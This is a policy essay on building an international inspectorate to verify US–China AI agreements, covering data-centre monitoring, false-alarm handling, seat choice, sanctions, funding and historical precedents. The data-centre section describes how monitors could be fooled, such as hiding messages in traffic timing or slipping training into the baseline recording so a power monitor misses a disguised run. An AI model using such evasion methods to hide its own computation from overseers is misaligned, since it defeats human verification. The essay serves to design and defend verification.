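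Iran's legal argument looks weak, and its refusal would also help it hide uranium if it wanted to. But it reasonably fears that the United States and Israel would use a report on the surviving uranium's location to target it. The agency's reports are nominally confidential, but Associated Press had seen the November report on the day member states received it. Iran has not publicly shown that inspectors helped choose any target, and both attackers had plenty of their own intelligence, but a government facing air strikes is unlikely to wait for proof.

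An AI body should keep locations and technical details out of anything it circulates widely. It could report that it had accounted for all the declared chips without naming the buildings that hold them. Full records could stay in a sealed file that a few named officials from each side may read on the body's premises.

### Evidence from a data centre

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a finished computation, unlike enriched uranium, leaves no physical trace for inspectors to measure. Inspectors therefore need a record, made while the chips are running, that the host cannot fake and they cannot read at will.

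One way to get such a record is to put network taps, which copy or measure passing data, on every cable in and out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap that sends the inspector only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but changing the data changes the hash. The host keeps the original data, and if it later swapped in something more innocent, the hashes would no longer match.

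To guard against leaks, the design puts a passive splitter in the outgoing fibre. The splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, and the host recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else went out. The host could cheat by hiding messages in the timing or labelling of its traffic, so the design also scrubs those. Each side needs to trust only simple optical parts that both can examine under a microscope, rather than the other's chips.

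The second step is to recompute samples of the declared work. In Cankaya's plan, the inspector picks hashes at random and the host feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. There, at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each rival and one by a third party, rerun the work and compare results. If the results all show that the work was as declared and within the rules, only that verdict leaves the room. If the host cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If the results differ, someone has to find out why.

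The number of random checks does not depend on how busy the data centre is. If the host has misreported a share *p* of its records, *k* checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, a host that misreports one record in a thousand has a 96 per cent chance of being caught. If it misreports one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27 per cent, so the governments would have to decide how large a violation they can tolerate.

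Harack and colleagues would instead build one jointly verified data centre, which would be easier to guard than dozens of sealed rooms. But the host would have to send its models and data there, which Cankaya's plan avoids. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

Both approaches need a sealed perimeter around the chips under inspection, because one hidden cable or radio link would let data bypass the taps. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch the boundary. Scher and Thiergart also suggested limiting how much data can cross it, so that the chips inside could still run models for users but could not be used efficiently in a training run spread over several sites.

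Inspectors can also check what a chip is doing by measuring the electricity it draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor then flagged any current that didn't match the recorded patterns. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

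A serious weakness of the method is that the monitor may learn to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold hid one disguised run completely. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely or make it on chips they controlled.

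By late 2026 engineers had piloted some of these pieces on real hardware:

- Amodo, an engineering firm, was building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips.
- Lucid Computing was running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes.
- The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic had demonstrated how two parties could inspect each other's code, according to Lawfare.

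Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* provides the first two descriptions but gives no results. The glass-splitter device was still a specification in June 2026, though its designers thought a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. There appears to be no jointly verified data centre yet, and no two rival governments appear to have tried any of these methods on each other.

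Rival powers that needed an agreement soon would have to rely more on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence alongside the technical methods. These three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This would mean asking a host government to admit more inspectors before the instruments that protect its secrets are ready.

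### Asking before accusing

Kimpson's false alarm looks harmless for one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day. (One alarm is a thin basis for a rate, and a real system would combine readings, but the problem would remain.)

Inspections would raise false alarms too. Suppose a body carries out 800 a year, one of which covers a real violation, using a test that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. It would raise about eight false alarms a year. If it followed up every alarm with an independent second test that had the same error rates, and reported a violation only when both tests were positive, it would raise fewer than one false alarm a decade, but its chance of catching a real violation would fall to 81 per cent.

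| | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 0.90 | 7.99 | about 10% |
| After a second test | 0.81 | 0.08 | about 91% |

A body that went public after one test would make about eight false accusations a year. Requiring a second test to confirm the first would nearly eliminate them, but the body would then miss 19 per cent of real violations instead of 10. It should therefore keep a record of any alarm that the second test does not confirm.

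The second test is much less useful if it isn't independent of the first. If half of the false alarms came from something that would also cause a false alarm in the second test, such as a badly recorded sample of permitted work, only about 17 per cent of the twice-confirmed alarms would be true. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For example, after an odd power reading, inspectors could recompute the work from those hours.

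There is good reason to ask the host privately first, because it often knows the innocent explanation. A government that has to answer in public tends to defend itself before it has found out what happened, and may then find it hard to admit even a harmless mistake. The body could tell both governments that it has an open query, without naming the site. At eight or nine a year, queries would become routine.

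Private questions also give a cheat time to destroy evidence or stall, as the years of unanswered questions in Iran suggest. So the host should have to preserve its records on the day of the alarm and reply within, say, two weeks, and the second test should go ahead whatever the reply. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on steps for attributing each anomaly to either error or malice. That may not always be possible, since some anomalies will stay unexplained.

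A country that cheats might also learn to blame every alarm on faulty equipment. The body can guard against this by counting each country's alarms. If the 800 inspections were split evenly, each country should have about four false alarms a year. If the errors were independent, a country that kept the rules would have twelve or more in only about one year in a thousand. Twelve alarms could still come from a bad batch of sensors, but the body would have good reason to replace the sensors and inspect again.

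## Choosing a seat and protecting the body from pressure

An AI body would have to keep its sealed files and hearing rooms in some country, whose police could search them and whose border officers could turn its staff away. This location is called the body's seat, and the law and government there affect its work. A good seat limits what the host can do, but it offers much less protection against a great power that controls the body's appointments, money or suppliers.

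A host country normally signs a treaty with the body, called a host agreement, promising that police will stay out of the premises, that local courts will not hear cases against officials over their work, and that people with business there will get visas. *Judicial Independence at International Courts and Tribunals* (Gulati, 2020) cites professional standards that require judges to be independent of the host country as well as the parties, which is why international judges tend to have legal immunity.

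Local judges do not always respect a host government's promise of immunity. In 2015 an appeals court in The Hague ruled against the European Patent Organisation in a dispute with staff unions, despite the organisation's immunity. The Dutch government told bailiffs not to enforce the ruling, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 2017. In arbitration, courts at the seat can also often annul an award. Two governments can reduce that risk by agreeing that only international law governs the proceedings.

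Visas cause more trouble. The United States must let delegates reach the UN in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI inspectorate would also need visas for the countries it inspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, before anyone knows where the next inspection will be.

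The host also has to keep spies out. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents beside the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of a hire car. But a security service that can catch spies is also well placed to spy on the body.

### Four cities

| City | Bodies there | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
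| The Hague | International Court of Justice, chemical weapons inspectors, Iran–US tribunal | NATO member that restricts chip equipment sales to China |
| Geneva | World Trade Organization, many UN offices | Switzerland adopted EU sanctions on Russia |
| Vienna | Atomic energy agency, test-ban organisation | Austria is militarily neutral but in the EU |
| Hong Kong | International Organization for Mediation | Chinese territory |

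The Hague has the most experience hosting international courts, and its existing courts help attract new ones. Koelling (2024) recounts in *The Independence and Empowerment of International Criminal Tribunals* that the city was already home to the International Court of Justice when it invited the UN to put the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal there. For an AI agreement, though, the Netherlands is nearly a party to the dispute. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricts their sale to China. In autumn 2025 it also took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, for about seven weeks.

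Geneva and Vienna look easier for both sides to accept. Hong Kong suited China as the site for the audit inspections and its mediation organisation, but American officials would be unlikely to store secrets about their laboratories there.

Governments have named few seats for AI bodies. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and the UN chose Geneva and New York for the first two meetings of its dialogue on AI governance. Neither the organization nor the dialogue is an inspectorate, and nobody appears to have formally proposed a seat for one that would cover the United States and China.

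### Whether the seat has decided anything

Disputes over location have held up talks. The Korean armistice negotiations began in 1951 at Kaesong, which communist forces controlled. The UN Command objected to the site, and the talks resumed at Panmunjom, between the two sides' lines. In 2022 Russia refused to attend Syrian constitutional talks in Geneva because Switzerland had joined the sanctions over Ukraine. American and Russian officials also moved a planned meeting on New START from Geneva to Cairo, but Russia still called it off the day before it was due to start.

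It is much harder to find a government that obeyed or rejected a ruling because of where the judges sat. Iran and the United States used a tribunal in The Hague for decades, while China rejected the South China Sea award issued in the same city. The United States accepted the International Court of Justice's ruling on the Gulf of Maine and rejected its ruling on Nicaragua, though the court sat in The Hague for both. Britain even let the commission on its Dogger Bank dispute with Russia meet in Paris, the capital of Russia's ally.

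The successes differed from the failures mostly in that both governments had consented to the particular case and had a say in who decided it. Two governments that can agree on those things can usually agree on a city too, so neutral seats look more effective than they are. A designer should let each side veto a seat, then concentrate on appointments and funding.

### American sanctions on a court in The Hague

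The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, China or Russia, but it can still try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. Marc Weller's *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces the American objection to the old principle that no international body may judge a state without its consent. Supporters of the court reply that any country can try foreigners for crimes on its soil, and may pass that power to a court it has joined.

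In February 2025 Donald Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and investigated American conduct in Afghanistan. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors. The last two were a trial lawyer and the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to the US Treasury's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (OFAC, 2026). In November Akane had to address the UN General Assembly by recorded message, in which she said that nine of the court's eighteen judges are now under sanctions (Akane, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, 2026).

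The sanctions freeze their targets' American assets and cut them off from American finance, with which nearly every international bank has close ties, according to The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*. The judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his bank accounts and his court email address, which Microsoft ran. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In a report described by Courthouse News, some of those under sanctions said that banks outside the United States had closed their accounts and that their children had lost American visas.

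European banks may not be legally bound by the sanctions, but they can still close a judge's account to protect their American business (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and Dutch police can do little to stop them.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures bar the court from using American banks, technology companies and dollars, but give American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it. James Patrick Sexton noted in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) that a court official had estimated that more than 90 per cent of its work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. The court has since reduced that dependence, and it reportedly paid staff months ahead in 2025 in case its banks cut it off. Sexton thought companies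 would already be looking to cut ties because the financial and reputational risk was too great for most of them. The United States can also withdraw its exemptions at any time.

The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to apply it before the American exemption expires. Sexton doubted that it would work, because most companies would rather pay an EU fine than lose access to American finance. The EU's experience with Iran supports Sexton's view, since large European companies left the country even after the EU used the statute to protect trade with it in 2018.

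The International Criminal Court's seat in The Hague has still helped against threats that the host country can control. A Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in December 2025, and the Netherlands refused a Russian request to extradite nine, according to The Hague Insider's *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months* (2026). The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that member states also moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa limits would have kept some people out.

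An AI body that both powers joined would avoid the objection about consent, at least at first. American sanctions rules on Iran have long exempted transactions related to the Iran–US tribunal's awards, and that tribunal sits in the same city as the criminal court. The two governments could go further and promise never to penalise the body's staff or suppliers. But a government angry enough to break the agreement might break that promise too, so the body should run its own email and keep accounts in several currencies.

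Computing hardware would be harder to replace. Any room where inspectors rerun training work would probably need American chips, and the US government could refuse to license new ones. A stock of spares would keep the room running for a few years, but the spares would soon be out of date.

### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by declining to fill vacancies, a less conspicuous way to attack a body than imposing sanctions.

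A WTO panel rules on a trade complaint first. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Members served four-year terms, renewable once. Every appointment needed a consensus of the whole WTO, so a single government could block it.

The Obama administration blocked a second term on the WTO Appellate Body for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea in 2016, citing rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The last member, Zhao Hong of China, left in November 2020. Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate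 Body Selection For 100th Time*.

American officials had several complaints, to which other governments and trade lawyers had replies.

| American objection | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| Appeals overran the 90-day limit | Cases had become more complex, and unfilled seats added to the delay |
| Members finished cases after their terms ended | Replacing a judge halfway would waste months |
| The body treated its old rulings as binding | Traders need similar cases to end the same way |
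| It reviewed facts and answered unnecessary questions | The parties raised many of those questions themselves |
| It created duties nobody had agreed to | The treaties were vague, and someone had to interpret them |

The last objection mattered most, and much of it concerned "zeroing", an American method of calculating whether a foreign company sells too cheaply. If a company made one sale at $10 below the fair price and another at $10 above it, the average shortfall would be zero. American officials counted the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, which gave an average shortfall of $5 and justified a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that the treaty did not ban it and required judges to accept any permissible reading. Some panels had agreed with the United States, so its objection had some legal support.

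In 2011 the Appellate Body also ruled that a Chinese state-owned company counted as a "public body", able to give subsidies, only if it exercised government authority. This made it harder for the United States to impose duties on goods made with cheap steel or loans from such companies.

In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the limits on the Appellate Body much as the United States had described them. The United States rejected it, arguing that members should first work out why the body had ignored the existing rules. The question was reasonable, but the United States proposed no text that would have ended its blockade. WTO members could also correct the judges by adopting an official interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they had never done so, and a great power that cannot get a ruling corrected has more reason to attack the court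 itself.

The damage spread because a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore appeal to a body with no members and leave the case undecided for good. In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed the next month. Other governments, including India and Indonesia, have done the same, and roughly 30 appeals are stuck.

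Governments still use the panels. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel to examine American duties, as reported in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Reform has been slower, and the General Council met for two days in October without deciding anything, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

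The EU, China and others created a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to take appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. By 2025 it covered more than 50 WTO members, counting each EU country. The United States, whose actions made the substitute necessary, had not joined, so the arrangement does not cover disputes with it. Joining exposed China to the risk of losing appeals, and in July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU and against China in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

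Gulati argued that if a court cannot have basic independence, it is better to go without it for a while than to keep it. That may be right for trade, where governments can fall back on negotiation and tariffs. Going without an inspectorate is riskier, because a few months without inspections could be long enough to hide a training run.

### Appointments that nobody can block

The obvious safeguard is a default appointment. If the two governments have not filled a vacancy within, say, 90 days, an appointing authority fills it from a list both governments approved earlier. Members could also stay in office until they are replaced, as judges of the International Court of Justice do.

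Longer, staggered terms slow a blockade. With seven members on evenly spaced four-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every seven months. A body that needs three members stops working after the fifth departure, just under three years into a blockade. The real blockade took about two and a half years to reach that point. With single nine-year terms, the fifth departure comes after more than six years, which is longer than an American presidential term, so the next president might lift the blockade in time.

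A government that cannot block appointments loses its last means of restraining judges who it thinks have exceeded their powers. American politicians worried about such overreach before the WTO existed. In 1994 Senator Bob Dole agreed to support the WTO after Bill Clinton backed a plan for American judges to review its rulings, with a route to withdrawal if they found three bad ones. Congress never set up the review, but the United States might not have joined a WTO whose appointments it could not block.

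### Mandates that expire

From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea, and the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. In its last years the panel investigated reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions remained in force.

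Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then formed their own monitoring team. It has published detailed reports, but it lacks the Russian and Chinese members that the old panel had, so Moscow and Beijing can dismiss its findings more easily.

Under automatic renewal, a body continues unless its members vote to close it. The UN inspectors in Iraq worked on this basis, so the United States could protect them and the sanctions by vetoing any attempt to end either. France, Russia and China disliked being unable to end the sanctions, and pressed for time limits on later ones. A similar rule in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal let any one of several governments bring back UN sanctions without the others being able to veto it. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

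Those reactions suggest that Beijing would not accept an AI inspectorate with no end date. It might accept a ten-year mandate that has a full review in the eighth year and renews automatically unless both governments object. But a government that benefits from outdated rules could then keep the inspectorate and its rules in place by not objecting. This is a real danger in AI, where a limit on computation could become meaningless in two years. The mandate should therefore let technical rules expire sooner than the inspectorate.

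### Removing the director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague. Its members had unanimously given him a second term, but in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he go. Washington was the largest contributor and had hinted that it might stop paying. That April the members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

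Bustani said the real reason for his dismissal was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the case for war. American officials denied this. In 2003 a tribunal that hears employment complaints from international staff found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his remaining salary and €50,000 in damages. The ruling did not establish why Washington wanted him out, and it came too late to put him back in office.

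An AI agreement could have three outside judges decide whether the director had committed serious misconduct before anyone could dismiss them. The judges should have a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, so that a suspension does not leave the body without a leader for long. The drawback is that both governments might be stuck with a director who is honest but incompetent. A single term of five or six years would limit how long that could last.

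### Withholding money

The UN shows how much damage unpaid dues can do. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments of an "imminent financial collapse" and said the regular budget could run out of cash by July. The United States owed more than $2 billion, about 95 per cent of the arrears. The UN's rules made things worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, including money it could not spend because it had never arrived. China pays in full but has often paid late in the year, which also leaves the UN short of cash.

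A body can protect itself by collecting its funding in advance, much as the Iran–US tribunal's security account held money to pay awards. An AI inspectorate costing $100 million a year would need $500 million to cover five years, or $250 million from each side. That is a small part of the cost of one large data centre. The account should be held outside both countries, and the governments should top it up every year, so that a missed payment gives warning years before the money runs out.

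Once the money is in the account, neither government can use the budget to punish waste, which would concern both legislatures. The US Congress closely guards its control over yearly spending. An outside auditor who reports to both governments would address some of that concern. The governments could also agree to cut the budget together, but neither should be able to cut it alone.

### Leaving openly

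A government could still quit despite these safeguards. It might also refuse to join, since it would be giving up every quiet way of stopping a body that might accuse it of cheating. The agreement should therefore allow either side to leave on, say, twelve months' notice, with inspections continuing until the last day. Leaving would then be public and slow, and it would still be difficult to deprive the body of judges or money.

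A clear exit also has a drawback, which is that a government may use it. The United States broke the WTO's appeals stage but stayed in the organisation, where it can still bring complaints and face them from other countries. It might have left if its only choices had been to obey or leave. The two governments could allow a partial exit, in which either side may suspend its consent to binding rulings but must keep admitting inspectors. A side that suspended its consent could not bring its own cases until the suspension ended.

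## Building a track record before the stakes are high

Even a government that could leave freely would hesitate to trust its most sensitive cases to a body that had never handled one. But a body that receives only trivial cases cannot show how it would handle serious ones. Seismologists faced this problem with nuclear tests and began by practising on events that no government could be blamed for.

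### Practising on earthquakes

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. The treaty banning such tests came twenty years later. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea for the group to two Swedish researchers who had decided that one-off meetings of experts led nowhere.

The group ran three worldwide trials, mainly on natural earthquakes. In 1984 stations sent brief summaries of each tremor over the network that weather services use. In 1991 they also sent full recordings, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third trial, from 1995 to 2000, fed data from more than 200 stations of several kinds into a single prototype centre in Arlington, which listed 99,212 events. The prototype's software then went to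 the permanent centre in Vienna.

If two centres located the same earthquake in different places, the scientists could look for the mistake without accusing anyone. Soviet and American experts kept meeting in the group through the hostile early 1980s, and a Chinese expert had joined them by 1986.

Under the mandate for the treaty talks, quoted by the Acronym Institute, negotiators had to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the trials became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, which later detected all six North Korean tests. The three had a stake in this success because they worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute. But NORSAR's own instruments passed an unusually good check. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that when researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet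 test records after the Cold War, they found that it had registered every test.

The rehearsals had made the monitoring network ready for use, but they did not create enough support for a test ban in the US Senate. In October 1999 it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that the network could detect very small explosions.

### Measuring each other's bombs

An earlier treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Each superpower estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

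magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + a correction for the local rock

The Americans had worked out *A* and *B* mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, so without a correction the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. When American scientists applied the Nevada formula to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

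In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers accepted that the formula needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) blames this choice for repeated American charges between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

The estimates also had random errors of up to a factor of two, so for a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 per cent of readings would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent methods reduces the error. With *n* methods that are each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√*n*), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

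The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site instead. Its method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The two governments agreed to try it together, at the Nevada test site on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

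The first result was awkward for the United States. CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists, using the kind of method the Americans had dismissed, put it at 140. American officials said the test had complied with the limit, which was plausible because CORRTEX could be wrong by 30 per cent. But they had been less willing to excuse similar readings from Soviet tests.

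After the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments were probably more useful for calibration. Each side could now work out the right correction for the rock, using an explosion of known size at the other's test site and the data the two had exchanged on past tests. In February 1990 the American government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely", and the treaty entered into force that December.

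Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* explains why this took so long. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, saw six agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably cheated. Reagan sided with those who thought it probably had. The seismologists who wanted a larger correction turned out to be right, but officials did not accept this until American instruments had measured a Soviet explosion on site.

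Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay arose because the agencies judging whether limits could be verified did not want more limits, and that some officials used the experiments to draw attention away from a complete ban. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because it needs a cable placed beside the bomb beforehand. AI trials also carry the risk that a government will use research on verification as a reason to postpone an agreement.

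Private scientists had acted sooner, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year, members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while still complaining about a lack of Soviet data.

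### The Jay Treaty commissions

Besides the boards for debts and captured ships, the Jay Treaty of 1794 set up a smaller commission to identify the St Croix River. The peace treaty of 1783 had made the St Croix part of the border between the United States and British North America, but the two governments disagreed about which river that was.

Britain and the United States each named one commissioner, and the two commissioners chose as the third Egbert Benson, an American judge who was related to the British commissioner and had grown up in his family. In 1798 the three agreed on the river that Britain had claimed, but followed a branch that gave the United States more land. Both governments accepted the result.

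Members of both larger boards disputed whether a majority could decide which claims the board had power to hear. The American members left the Philadelphia board over this, and their government neither sent them back nor replaced them. The British members in London raised the same objection, but the foreign secretary, Lord Grenville, told them to decide every question "according to the conviction of their consciences". *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations* (Schwarzenberger, 1978) reports that they did, and that the London board finished its work in 1804.

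The two countries went on to submit many more disputes to outsiders or joint commissions, some of them much larger.

| Decision | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1798 | Identity of the St Croix | Both accepted |
| 1804 | Captured American ships | Britain paid |
| 1822 | Enslaved people who left with British forces | Tsar ruled for the US; Britain later paid |
| 1831 | Northern border of Maine | US rejected the Dutch king's line |
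| 1855 | Private claims on both sides | Both paid |
| 1872 | The *Alabama* and other warships | Britain paid |

Progress was uneven. The United States and Britain went to war in 1812, only eight years after the London board finished. After the Dutch king's ruling failed, militias faced each other on the Maine border in 1838–39, and the governments settled the line by negotiation in 1842.

Schwarzenberger found that leading legal textbooks largely ignored the commissions until the end of the nineteenth century. But diplomats had their own records and seem to have learned from them. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 again used national commissioners for border disputes, with a friendly ruler to decide if they disagreed. This removed the lottery that had given the debts board a partisan fifth member.

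### Being right about Iraq

An inspectorate can also build a reputation by disappointing a powerful supporter. The United States pushed for the Security Council resolution that sent UNMOVIC and the IAEA back into Iraq in November 2002, and expected them to find banned weapons.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Inspectors had also found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. A few weeks earlier Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, had questioned an American interpretation of satellite photographs. But he had also criticised Iraq's cooperation and ordered it to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq destroyed about 70 of them before the war.

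The United States invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. In 2004 an American-led search team of more than a thousand people concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the time of the invasion. Blix had suspected that Iraq was hiding some, so UNMOVIC's record is better evidence of honest reporting than of foresight.

Being right did little to improve the inspectors' standing in Washington. In 2005 the Bush administration tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, and gave up when other governments would not support it. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council closed it in 2007.

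Other governments' support for ElBaradei suggests that the findings helped the agency's reputation elsewhere, though some may have just wanted to resist American pressure. Governments accused of cheating could conclude that letting inspectors in might not protect them, since it had not saved Iraq from invasion.

### Does a good record create trust?

Friendlier relations might explain both the successful cases and the greater trust. Posner and Yoo see tribunals as problem-solving tools that do not change what states want. If they are right, an early record may show only that two governments were already willing to cooperate.

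The best evidence on whether a track record matters comes from periods when a body's record and the parties' relations moved in different directions. The Jay Treaty commissions began when Britain and the United States were close to war, so they did not grow out of good relations. Their success did not prevent the War of 1812, but the two governments used commissions again as soon as the war ended. They may have done so because the earlier commissions had worked, or just because they had more borders to settle.

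*Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the nuclear measurements as a product of the thaw in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. It also quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, who remembered both sides building trust step by step.

Yet better relations had not ended the American accusation. In June 1988, six months after the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, the director of the US arms control agency still called Soviet violations of the test limit "likely". The government dropped the word only after the joint measurements. A new president had taken office in the meantime, so the measurements may not fully explain the change. Still, the sequence suggests that better relations make a joint trial possible, and that the trial can then settle a technical doubt that remains despite the goodwill.

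### What AI trials exist

By December 2026, the United States and China had not announced any joint test of an AI model. Some members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has existed since November 2024, have tested models together, but China is not a member.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange testing methods and discuss red lines only after a period of confidence-building. It says the 2024 talks in Geneva were disappointing partly because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

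Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also favours sharing methods and warnings of new threats, and thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan argues that technical discussions can show whether the other side understands a risk, but not whether it will act on it. A test for a harmful ability could also help someone build it, so the first exchanges should avoid subjects such as designing pathogens.

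Trial inspections are even less advanced. Amodo's pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed use real chips, but neither is a US–Chinese inspection, and no official proposal for one appears to exist. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo cites the 1988 measurements as a model. The incident channel exists on paper, but neither government has published a shared incident report or announced a drill.

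A standing group of experts could start work before there is any agreement to verify. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Brazil and Norway have proposed such a group for nuclear disarmament, inspired by the seismologists. An AI version would need long-term funding and a mandate to run trials, so that it did more than hold meetings.

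### Pass marks

The two governments should agree on what counts as success before each stage begins. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the exact numbers matter less than setting them in advance.

| Stage | Mark for moving on |
|---|---|
| Both sides test the same open model | Same result on 190 of 200 tasks, twice running |
| Incident drills | Each side answers 19 of 20 surprise alerts within an hour, and reports one real incident before the press does |
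| Volunteer data centre | Inspectors catch 29 of 29 planted violations, with no false alarm in 299 clean checks |
| One working data centre in each country | Six of six visits admitted on three days' notice, and each side corrects a finding against it within 60 days |

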